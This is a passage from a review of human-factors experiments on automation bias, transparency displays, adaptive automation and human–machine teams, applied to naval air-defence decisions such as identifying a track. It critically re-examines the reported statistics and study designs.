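| Performance of the same task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness (SA) | 11 | −.29 |

People with more automation did better while it worked and worse after it broke down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for choosing an action. In those experiments, the degree of automation correlated +.68 with normal performance and −.90 with performance after a breakdown. This result is the main evidence for the common advice that designers should automate information analysis more readily than decisions.

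The −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems to come from only two of the six experiments, both by the Berlin group, since the others did not test a return to manual control. In one of these two, with 56 students, the problem appeared with the aid that carried out the actions, not the one that only recommended them. This result therefore does not exactly match the advice about where the danger lies.

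The result for SA is also less clear than the average suggests. Five experiments found that SA fell as automation increased, two found that it rose, and four found no effect, including Cummings and Mitchell's study of people supervising several drones. The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor SA, so its result for SA partly reflects automation bias. The researchers ranked conditions by statistical significance, so an experiment with too few participants to detect an effect could count as showing none.

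An earlier experiment on the capsule task found the opposite of the lumberjack effect. Participants whose aid acted unless they vetoed it recovered better from a breakdown than those whose aid only recommended actions. The veto group had also spent more time checking the diagnoses. However, the veto had a fixed time limit that the other group did not face, which may have caused the difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, argue more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that experiments on simple systems cannot reliably predict performance in complex ones. They would prefer to study complex workplaces directly and develop design principles from what they find. This would be slow and expensive for a navy, but a warship has many more crew members, displays and sources of error than a simulated capsule.

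### Submarine track management

Shayne Loft and colleagues in Australia have tested the pattern on a task much closer to naval command and control (C2). Participants, mostly students, watch contacts move across a simulated submarine's display. They classify each contact from its behaviour, mark the point where it will come closest to the submarine, and decide when to dive.

Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft (2017) tested automation that gathered and analysed information but made no decisions. Continuous use improved performance and reduced workload, but participants had worse situation awareness than those without the automation. They also did worse on a separate, non-automated task that needed the same kind of information. A designer could easily miss this effect. If software calculates where each contact will be closest, the operator may stop noticing the contacts' headings and then do badly at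 another job that depends on them. When the automation stopped, participants returned to manual work without a significant loss of performance.

*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), by Monica Tatasciore, Vanessa Bowden, Loft and others, compared information automation with automation that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the researchers either removed the automation or made it give wrong advice.

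- Information automation improved performance moderately, but reduced SA and performance on the separate task.
- Decision automation improved performance more and reduced workload. It did no more damage than information automation to SA or to the separate task.
- Participants in both groups recovered when the automation disappeared or gave wrong advice.

By the usual rule, the group that received recommendations should have done worse when the automation failed. It did not, possibly because the evidence remained on the same display as the advice, so participants could still classify a contact themselves. The task may also have kept them busy enough with the contacts to stay aware of them.

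In a further study by Tatasciore, Bowden, Visser and Loft, some participants received recommended classifications, while others had software that classified the contacts itself. The second group had a lower workload than participants without automation and no worse situation awareness. But when the software began to misclassify contacts, they were less likely to notice than participants who received recommendations, and immediately afterwards they classified contacts less accurately than participants who had never had automation.

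Experiments on recovery therefore need to test separately whether operators can take over by hand when they know the software has stopped, and whether they notice when it is wrong. The destroyer's officer, who has the wrong label for track 1234, faces the second and harder task. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated the two by comparing an aid that gave incorrect advice with one that gave none, each time at its first failure after a long run of correct answers.

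### Advice from AI

The advice in most of these experiments came from simple programs or from scripts that imitated them. In recent experiments, researchers tell participants that the advice comes from AI, and some use a real language model.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually gave an opinion, and they could change their answer. The advice was wrong in about half the cases.

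In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. When only trials in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimates, adjusted for background, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets were about as likely to change their answers for a human analyst as for an AI, so they were probably responding to advice in general.

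Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated than the public, and suggest that their training may be the reason. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but each score came from only five aircraft.

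Cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). This is generally sensible, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result therefore shows that cadets pay attention to claims about testing, but doesn't show that they can tell good advice from bad.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading. Cadets received AI advice in about 44% of their 1,180 easier trials, or roughly 519, and the analysis covers 516. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, where keeping that answer was not a rejection of advice.

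A virtual-reality experiment found much more harm. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) had 17 people look for targets from a simulated drone. A frame appeared around each object as it came into view, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants had about two and a half seconds to decide, and knew that the AI made mistakes. In poor light, they were right only 43.5% of the time when the frame was the wrong colour, which the published averages imply happened in roughly 15% of trials.

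Baker and colleagues also combined participants' answers by computer to simulate teams of eight deciding by majority vote. The simulated teams were right 99% of the time when the AI was right and 42.6% when it was wrong. Voting did not protect against the AI's errors because everyone had seen the same wrong colour. Even the answers people felt most sure of were right only about 58% of the time. A program that classified objects from the participants' brain activity reached 68.3% accuracy for a simulated team of eight, but this came from a later analysis of recordings, and no crew has used the program to make a decision.

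A companion paper, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), compared a fast, less accurate AI with a slower, more accurate one. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. When the AI was right, the figures were 87.1% and 90.3%. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, arguing that a delayed cue lets people form their own view first. But the two AIs also differed in accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of accuracy. Both papers report the same number of participants, sex ratio and average age. The participants may well be the same people, in which case the second paper is not an independent replication.

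Timing may still explain part of the large gap between the cadets and the drone operators. The cadets had to commit to an answer before receiving any advice, while the drone operators saw the object and the AI's advice almost together. The drone task was also darker and faster. A navy could test the timing explanation at little expense by giving the same officers the same tracks, showing the label from the start in half the trials and only after a first judgement in the rest.

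The language-model experiments used civilian tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy well above the unaided level on the questions it had answered correctly, but gave no meaningful improvement on the others. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. The comparison resembles the earlier one between information and decision automation, because people who did not see a finished answer had to keep reasoning for themselves.

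*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found both over-reliance and under-reliance on a small language model that helped people answer science questions. In the control group, over-reliance was 56.4% when users' trust was high, and under-reliance was 65.1% when trust was low. Both fell when the assistant chose its explanations to suit the user's trust. The two groups had only 30 people each, and neither performed a ship-defense task.

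A language model is more likely to give staff officers a plan than a label. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's trust in plans from a language model and from conventional planning software. A plan's correctness had the largest effect on their trust and on their ability to judge it. Explanations helped them judge plans more accurately but hardly changed their trust. This is encouraging, but people could check these plans against the formal rules of a small planning problem. An officer reviewing a course of action for an air campaign has no such rules for judging whether the enemy will react as the plan assumes.

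The older pattern therefore holds for AI in that people gain from good advice and often go wrong with bad advice. There is much less evidence on whether AI that recommends military decisions does more harm than AI that organises information, because these experiments did not compare the two on a military task.

### What students can show about crews

In the 2014 meta-analysis, 14 of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. The results did not differ noticeably between the two groups, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference. The studies of pilots and air traffic controllers also found that wrong advice or imperfect automation made performance worse, so the basic effect is not limited to students.

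Laboratory experiments could overestimate or underestimate the size of the effect. A student has a few hours' practice, no colleagues to ask and no responsibility for the outcome. A trained officer knows how returning fighters usually behave and can call the carrier's air controller, so a student may accept more wrong labels than the officer would. But an aid in a laboratory might be wrong in one case out of five. If failures affect people more than successes do, as the Berlin group found, such frequent mistakes keep participants alert. An officer who has seen thousands of correct labels over several months may check less than a student would.

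If researchers make failures rarer, they learn less from each person, who can experience a first failure only once. Suppose 20 people use one aid and 20 use another, and 15 in the first group notice the failure but only 10 in the second. That difference of 25 percentage points is not statistically significant. Many experiments therefore use failure rates that would be unacceptable in a real display.

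A finding that one aid works better than another is more likely to hold on a ship than the error rate measured for either, because using students and short sessions affects the results for both aids. It may still not hold, since an aid that helps a beginner may hinder an expert. A navy could use these experiments to decide which aids to test further. To find out how often its own officers would accept a wrong label, it would need trained crews, weeks of ordinary work with the aid, and a fault that nobody had warned the crews about.

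## Laboratory experiments on displays meant to keep operators informed

People who accept wrong advice often cannot see what the aid based it on. A display that shows the aid's reasoning ought to help them reject bad advice and follow good advice with less hesitation. Designers have also tried showing how uncertain the aid is, having software step in when an operator's attention lapses, and asking for the operator's judgement before showing the aid's advice. Any of these might improve situation awareness (SA), calibrated reliance, both or neither, and most could slow the operator down.

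### One message at three levels

Transparency is how much a display reveals about a system's aims, reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty. Many military experiments on transparency use a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a U.S. Army report. The model adapts Endsley's three levels to what the operator knows about the software: what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

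Suppose the cruiser's software recommends firing at track 1234, which is 17 nautical miles from the carrier. Each level adds a line to the on-screen message.

| Level | What the message adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Aim and proposal | "Task: defend carrier. Track 1234: hostile. Recommendation: engage." |
| 2. Reasoning | "No IFF reply. Descending towards carrier at 340 knots. Flight schedule: no access." |
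| 3. Expected outcome and uncertainty | "On present course, reaches carrier in three minutes. Chance that track is hostile: 50%." |

An officer who sees only the first line can obey or ignore it. The second line shows that the software has not used the flight schedule, so the officer knows to call the carrier's air controller. The third shows how long there is to do so. But the software can display only the uncertainties its programmers anticipated. If the ship's IFF equipment has failed without anyone knowing, "no IFF reply" will look like evidence against the aircraft at every level.

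### Advice on which vehicle to send

The best-known test of the model is Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent's recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, while their workload and response times did not rise.

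These conditions probably favoured transparency, because an agent that is wrong 37.5% of the time gives people good reason to keep checking it. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar agent in a task where people defended a base with several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Later researchers also count this experiment among those in which transparency made people use advice more accurately without slowing them down.

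Some of the Australian researchers who ran the submarine experiments have since used another uncrewed-vehicle task to measure separately how well people accept correct advice and how well they reject wrong advice, which a single "accuracy" score combines. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. The students had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, weight each factor as the mission specified, and allow for conditions such as rain along the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

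At low transparency, the display showed only how heavily the aid weighted each factor. At high transparency, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of how it had calculated the ratings. If the aid had not accounted for rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and participants could discover the omission by checking the map. Some participants also saw a label showing the aid's confidence in its advice.

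| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, no confidence label | 85% | 91% |
| Correct advice accepted, with confidence label | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected, no confidence label | 72% | 73% |
| Wrong advice rejected, with confidence label | 72% | 73% |

High transparency helped people accept good advice but made almost no difference to how often they rejected bad advice. With high transparency, they also decided about a second faster and reported slightly less workload.

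The usual summary statistic hides this difference. Psychologists measure how well people tell good advice from bad with a score called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The sensitivity score d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correct advice that people accept, F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. With the average figures for people who saw no confidence label, d′ is 1.04 − (−0.58) = 1.62 at low transparency and 1.34 − (−0.61) = 1.95 at high transparency. The published scores, 1.79 and 2.18, differ because they are averages of each person's own d′. About nine-tenths of the improvement comes from people accepting more correct advice. Transparency improved discrimination, but people at high transparency still accepted about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations.

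That matters more on a warship than in the experiment, where every mistake counted equally. When the aid advises firing, operators who accept more of its correct advice stop more missiles, but if they still accept the same share of its wrong advice, they shoot down as many friendly aircraft as before.

The gain over having no aid was also small. In 20 practice missions without the aid, participants chose the right vehicle 82 to 84% of the time. The figures in the table imply that with the aid they were right 82 to 83% of the time at low transparency and about 86.5% at high transparency. Participants were still learning during practice, so their unaided accuracy might have been higher later.

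Other experiments with such tasks have produced mixed results on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. A 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues found that more transparency made people reject less wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told participants beforehand how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected an unreliable aid, but not when they expected a reliable one. They may have stopped examining the added information once they believed the aid was usually right. If so, transparency helps least with aids that rarely fail, which operators also check least.

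Letting people decide when to see the reasoning has not solved this problem. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, expected people to study the information more closely if they had asked for it. Participants asked for it on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but they were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Making the consequences of a mistake more serious did not make them ask more often. Transparency that was always high did not improve accuracy in this study either, though it made people faster. High transparency did improve accuracy when the researchers pooled their experiments with this task, so the effect is probably real but too small to appear every time. The researchers also note that high transparency has not offset the harm done by time pressure or a second task, both of which are normal in a combat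 information centre.

### Does transparency improve SA?

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found that only nine of 17 studies had measured SA. Some found an improvement and others found no effect. In one, people who monitored a robotic squad member understood and predicted the situation better when the display included hazards, constraints and uncertainties. In another, on helicopters working with uncrewed aircraft, symbols for the agent's reasons and predictions raised scores on SAGAT, the test that freezes the simulation. In a third, nuclear control-room operators rated their own SA higher on SART, but they may only have felt better informed.

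Operators' situation awareness could improve without their reliance on the software becoming better calibrated. An officer might know every reason the software labeled track 1234 hostile and still not know that the aircraft is friendly. To learn that, the officer needs a source that the software did not use.

### Showing uncertainty

Tatasciore's labels for the aid's confidence had no significant effect on overall accuracy, time or workload, although they seem like an obvious remedy for misplaced trust. The labels read "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and participants learned that these meant 90% and 60%.

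Participants paid attention to the confidence labels. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted 91% of the aid's correct advice but rejected only 64% of its wrong advice. When it was "somewhat confident", they accepted 87% of the correct advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice, and took nearly two seconds longer. The labels changed how readily participants agreed with the aid but did not make them better at telling which advice was wrong. High transparency did not change this pattern.

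An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had a more encouraging result. It gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence in each case followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked fairly well because that advice was right only 25% of the time. In Tatasciore's experiment, "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time, so rejecting all of it would have caused more mistakes than it prevented. A confidence label helps most when it separates right advice from wrong sharply enough for a simple rule to work, and designers can check this before they display it.

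Users may dislike seeing uncertainty even when it helps them. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, performance rose when the display included uncertainty, but usability seemed to fall. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, also warn that showing uncertainty may reduce usability and trust. Lower trust may be appropriate when an agent is wrong three times in eight. A navy that chose displays based on crews' preferences might reject the one that made crews more accurate.

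Designers of a common operational picture also have to decide where to show uncertainty. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes an experiment with a military map display showing targets identified by AI. One version printed the probabilities in a label beside each target. The other showed a dot, and users had to move the cursor over it to read the details. The researchers paused the scenario at decision points to test users' situation awareness, which was highest with the labels. The sample was small, and the result may show mainly that people don't look for information they have to uncover. Permanent labels would also crowd a map with hundreds of tracks.

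The number on the label also has to reflect the base rate. For the "hostile" labels in the earlier example, the display should print 50%, not the aid's overall accuracy of 95%. The software can calculate the 50% only if someone supplies a realistic estimate of what proportion of tracks are hostile.

### Automation that steps in

Operators also miss changes on their displays that have nothing to do with advice. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had 16 people run short reconnaissance missions with an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle. They identified targets, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls and pressed a key whenever an icon on the map moved. In a preliminary experiment, people had noticed 35% of the moves while they were working with the aircraft and 13% while another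 part of the screen was flashing.

Adaptive automation takes over work only when some sign suggests that the operator needs help. The sign can be an event in the battle, a physiological signal or, as in this experiment, poor performance. Halfway through each five-minute mission, the software checked how many of four moves the person had noticed. If the person had noticed fewer than half, a program took over target identification. In a comparison condition with fixed automation, the program took over at the same moment regardless of the score.

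| After the halfway point | No automation | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| SA questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload for the whole mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly helped. Adaptive automation appears to have helped more, but its advantage on the SA questions was not statistically significant, and each half of a mission included only two such questions.

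Adapting to the operator does not readily explain this advantage. Participants scored so badly in the first half that the adaptive program took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. In those 60, they received the same help at the same time as in the fixed condition. The advantage might be due to chance, or participants might have reacted differently for some reason the experiment did not record. The results are good evidence that taking a task away from an overloaded operator helps, but weak evidence that it helps more when done adaptively.

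The experiment also did not test calibrated reliance, since it did not examine what people did when the program misidentified a target. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo acknowledge in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) that critics have long objected that adaptive automation makes a system less predictable. If identification software started labelling tracks in the middle of a raid, the cruiser's crew would have to notice the change and remember which labels were their own. In the 2009 experiment, a spoken and written message announced the takeover and the program then stayed on until the mission ended, which would be easier to follow than a system that switched back and forth.

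### Cues for what the operator has not looked at

Some aids leave the work with the operator and only point out what he or she has missed. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested such an aid with 25 students, most of them in military training programmes. Each student commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, using three uncrewed aircraft to search for missiles, and had to follow several large displays. An eye tracker monitored where the student looked on the main map. The display showed a message or a flashing red box only if the student had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of an aircraft, within three seconds.

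Students scored higher with the cues than without them. The score combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. But only students who did the run without cues first clearly improved. Those who started with the cues did about as well in both runs.

Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may work best for people who already know the task. A simpler explanation is that students improved with practice. If the cues and the practice from a first run each add five points, students who start without cues might score 60 and then 70, because they gain both. Students who start with cues would score 65 twice, because practice makes up for losing the cues. This example produces the same pattern even though the cues help both groups equally. Testing separate groups with and without cues, as Jei and colleagues recommend, would remove the effect of practice.

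The cues did not significantly speed up students' first decisions after an interruption. Most students (88%) said they had not noticed the cues. That is an advantage over alarms, which people find annoying, but it makes it less clear how the cues helped.

The experiment did not measure SA or reliance on advice, although one student reported feeling "a little more secure and aware". The system would give no cue to an officer who glanced at a new IFF reply without taking it in. It would also not help with the false label on track 1234, because it can draw attention only to changes it has detected.

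### Explanations, and asking for a judgement first

Explanations can raise trust without making people better at catching errors. In Tatasciore's 2024 experiment, people who saw no confidence labels rated their trust in the aid at an average of 2.3 out of 5 at low transparency and 2.6 at high transparency, but they rejected hardly any more of its wrong advice at high transparency. An explanation of a wrong recommendation can still look careful. If it lists four factors and gets one wrong, a reader has to check all four to find the mistake.

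People are also more likely to accept advice that fits what they have learned. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an aid for avoiding collisions at sea. Users had been reluctant to follow its advice to turn left in front of another ship, because their instructions were to turn right and pass behind. When the researchers built this rule into the aid and told users about it, people followed its advice much more often. The researchers changed both the advice and the explanation, so the result does not show the effect of the explanation alone.

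In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the information about the aid's calculations separately from its recommendation. They gave 142 students the vehicle-selection task with different amounts of this information, and each student did half the missions with a recommendation and half without. After choosing a vehicle, students who had seen the calculations also reported whether the calculations were accurate.

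Participants were better at spotting faulty calculations without a recommendation, presumably because they had to use the figures themselves. But they chose the right vehicle more often, and faster, with one. More information raised trust with or without a recommendation, but significantly improved choices only with one. In this task, the aid helped mainly by combining many numbers. Identifying an aircraft may involve less arithmetic, in which case the crew would lose less by working without a recommendation.

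A judgement-first design tries to keep both benefits. The officer enters an identification for track 1234 before the software shows its own. Gegoff's experiment suggests that the officer would examine the evidence more closely, but it doesn't show what would happen once the software's identification appeared, because participants either had the recommendation from the start or never saw it. The West Point cadets answered before they saw the AI's opinion and seldom switched to a wrong answer, but no comparison group saw the opinion first, so the order may not be the reason. If answering first does help, experiments on calibrated reliance will make people look better calibrated than they would be on a ship, because these experiments usually record a first answer before showing the advice.

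The main drawback of a judgement-first display is the time it takes. Tatasciore's participants took about 14 seconds to choose a vehicle by themselves in practice, and just under 11 with a highly transparent aid. A judgement-first display would take the full 14 seconds, plus any time people needed to reconsider. Asking for a first judgement only when the software had labelled a track hostile would save time but defeat the purpose, because operators could infer the label from the request. The software would have to ask about some "friendly" tracks as well. If the imaginary crew with 8,000 tracks and 760 "hostile" labels also judged 760 randomly chosen friendly tracks, they would make 1,520 judgements. At 14 seconds each, that is about six hours of work over a whole deployment, but much of it would come during raids, when the crew has the least time.

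## Team experiments on shared information and machine teammates

An officer who doubts the label on track 1234 can ask someone who has other evidence, such as the carrier's air controller. Experimenters imitate this by giving each team member only part of the information the team needs, and they record who passes what to whom. In some experiments, software replaces one of the members.

### Pooling clues in ELICIT

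The International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust* describes ELICIT, a software platform which the U.S. Department of Defense sponsored to study how a team's organisation affects shared awareness and performance. Participants receive short clues about a fictional terrorist attack and have to work out who will attack what, where and when. Nobody receives enough clues to solve the problem alone, but participants can send clues to each other or post them on simulated websites.

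In the usual version, 17 people play. In the hierarchy, four small teams, each with a leader, work on one of the four questions each, and a coordinator combines their answers. In the networked "edge" organisation, nobody is in charge and everyone can see every website. The comparison tests one part of the network-centric argument, the claim that better-connected people will share more information and so understand more.

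Manso, a member of a NATO research group, ran ELICIT with software agents at several degrees of networking. Organisations that were more networked produced more shared information and shared awareness, and coordinated better without orders. However, "coordinated C2", which lies between the extremes, achieved the most for the effort. If every member sends every clue to everyone else, the team spends much of its effort on clues that most members do not need.

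Software agents follow programmed rules and do not get bored or doubt a colleague, so these runs show what each organisation makes possible but not how people will behave in it. The evidence from people is less clear. Researchers analysing ELICIT data from several countries were surprised that hierarchical and edge teams worked in broadly the same way. They suggested that the game's fixed hierarchy and single correct solution might explain this. Another group found that the effect of trust depended on how the team was organised, and that high trust did not necessarily lead to good performance.

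Playing ELICIT is more like intelligence work than air defence. The answer does not change during the game, so a team can keep collecting clues until they fit together, whereas the air defence officers deciding what to do about track 1234 have about three minutes.

### More reports, but no better decisions

Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and several universities published two experiments in 2016 on how the amount of information affects decisions under time pressure. In the first, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory each directed four units to capture targets hidden on a grid. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and participants received one, five or nine reports of its position. Each report had a 50% chance of being right, and wrong reports were off by one square horizontally or vertically.

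Several such reports can be much more useful than one, but only to someone who combines them correctly. If errors in all four directions are equally likely, the reports imply the following.

| Reports of the target's position | Where the target is |
|---|---|
| C7 | 50% chance of C7, 12.5% for each of the four squares next to it |
| C7 and C7 | 80% chance of C7, 5% for each of the four squares next to it |
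| C7 and C8 | 50% chance of C7, 50% chance of C8 |
| C7 and C9 | Certainly C8 |

The last row is the most informative pair, although neither report names the right square.

Participants took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report, and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine. The difference was not significant. The researchers also wrote a program that combined the same reports perfectly. The program was much faster with five reports than with one, and gained little more from nine. The extra reports were therefore useful, but people could not take advantage of them.

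With nine reports per target, a new report arrived about every 1.7 seconds while the participant was also moving four units. Anyone who stopped to compare reports on one target fell behind on the next. Acting on the first report was also a reasonable shortcut, since it was never off by more than one square. More accurate and relevant information improves a decision only if its value outweighs the effort of reading and combining it, and that effort increases with every report.

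In the second experiment, students worked in 28 pairs. One student acted as an intelligence officer, who read the reports and marked likely positions on a map, and the other as an operations officer, who sent the units. In some pairs each member saw only the information for their own role, and in others both saw everything. The pairs who saw everything did not differ significantly in how fast they captured targets, but they rated their situation awareness (SA) lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 against 3.76).

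The researchers suggest that people who can see their partner's information start to second-guess the partner. When both members saw everything, some operations officers acted well before their partner had marked some targets and long after the partner had marked others. Pairs were slower in rounds where this timing varied most. An operations officer who sometimes also does the intelligence officer's job may act quickly on one target but fall behind on the next few.

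The result for SA is weaker than it looks. Participants rated themselves, so the scores may reflect confidence. Several questions also asked how much mental effort the task took, so people who saw everything may have scored lower partly because they had more to read. The analysis also treated the two members of a pair as independent, although they played the same game and affected each other's experience. Still, the experiment does not support the common assumption that sharing everything improves awareness. Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016) also question this assumption in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*.

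The pairs received reports from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. The display labelled the sources correctly, gave no label, or swapped the labels. Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target with correct labels, 13.2 with none and 17.0 with swapped labels, and only the swapped labels made a significant difference.

Pairs may have gained little from correct labels because they could identify the better source themselves. Each source reported twice on every target. If errors were independent, the good source's two reports would match for about 81% of targets, and the bad source's for about 21%. After a few targets, an attentive player would know which source to believe. Swapped labels contradicted that evidence. A navy that marks some sources on its common picture as reliable should make sure the marks are right, because a wrong mark can do more harm than no mark.

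### Software in the pilot's seat

Nancy Cooke's group in Arizona has tested teams in which software is a member, whereas in the experiments above it only carried information. Three people, or two people and a program, operate a simulated uncrewed aircraft and photograph as many targets as they can in 40 minutes. The navigator tells the pilot where the next target is and what speed and altitude limits apply. The pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera. The photographer then tells the others whether the picture is good, so they can move on. They communicate by text chat.

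In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) compared 30 three-member teams, ten with each of three kinds of pilot. The first kind was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. The second was a novice, like the other two team members. The third was an experimenter who followed a script to ask for and pass on information at the right moments.

| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
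|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Teams with the software pilot scored about as well overall as teams of novices, with no significant difference between them. But the software flew worse than the novices did, and its teams took longer at each target and sent fewer status updates. In the other two groups, teammates asked each other fewer questions as the missions went on, presumably because they had learned what the others would need. The teams with software asked few questions at the start and about as few at the end.

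The researchers also introduced surprises, such as a new target in the middle of a mission, and measured team SA by whether the team dealt with them. Teams with an expert pilot had about four times the odds of success of novice teams, and about seven times the odds of teams with software. The software and novice teams did not differ significantly.

In 120 runs with simple programs as its teammates, the software pilot had scored 889, above the human novices' average. With human teammates it scored 608. The program could fly the aircraft and identify the information it needed, but it was poor at predicting what its teammates needed. Testing it without people therefore gave a misleading idea of how useful it would be in a human crew. The same could be true of identification software that a manufacturer tests only on recorded tracks.

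In four of its 50 missions, the software stopped communicating. The researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates. Counting them as zero instead would lower the team average only to about 270, so the comparison with novices would not change much. But a warship's crew would be more concerned about the failures themselves than about their effect on the average.

The journal article *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compares the same three kinds of team. It comes from the same project, so it should not count as an independent replication.

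The software's limited English also held its teams back, because human members had to write to it in set phrases from a template. Current language models understand ordinary messages and would not need the template, but they could still fail to send information when their teammates need it. For example, a model could wait for the destroyer's officer to ask before mentioning that the carrier's controller has called track 1234 friendly.

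People might also work less well with software simply because they know it is software. To test this, Cooke and colleagues studied 20 other teams, all with a human pilot, but told half of them that the pilot was a computer. The two groups scored almost the same, 256 and 259. Those told the pilot was a computer liked the pilot more. They also made more suggestions in total, 696 against 511, although the average difference was not significant. The deception may not have worked well. When asked afterwards, 90% of the people in this group said they had suspected a human, but the question itself may have prompted that answer.

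### When the machine teammate fails

In a later experiment with the same task, an experimenter played an AI pilot so that the researchers could control exactly how it failed. Twenty-two teams each flew ten missions, spread over two days that were a week or two apart. Sometimes a display went blank, and the person using it had to get the information from a teammate. At other times the pilot asked the same question repeatedly, left a target before the photographer was ready, or adjusted the altitude for the wrong target. The last mission also included a simulated cyber-attack.

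As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures, and they dealt poorly with the cyber-attack. The decline may not mean that teams were getting worse at handling the pilot, because some failures were more complex than others. But a wrong altitude, like a misclassified contact in the submarine experiments, is much easier to miss than a blank screen.

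The researchers divided the teams into three groups by performance and counted how often members volunteered information.

| Messages volunteered per minute | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best eight teams | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Middle seven teams | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Weakest seven teams | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

Every group communicated more when something went wrong, but the best teams increased their messages most when the pilot failed. This fits Cooke and Gorman's view that a team's awareness lies in how its members interact. It does not prove that volunteering information caused the success, because the researchers ranked the teams by how many failures they overcame and designed the failures so that communication would solve them.

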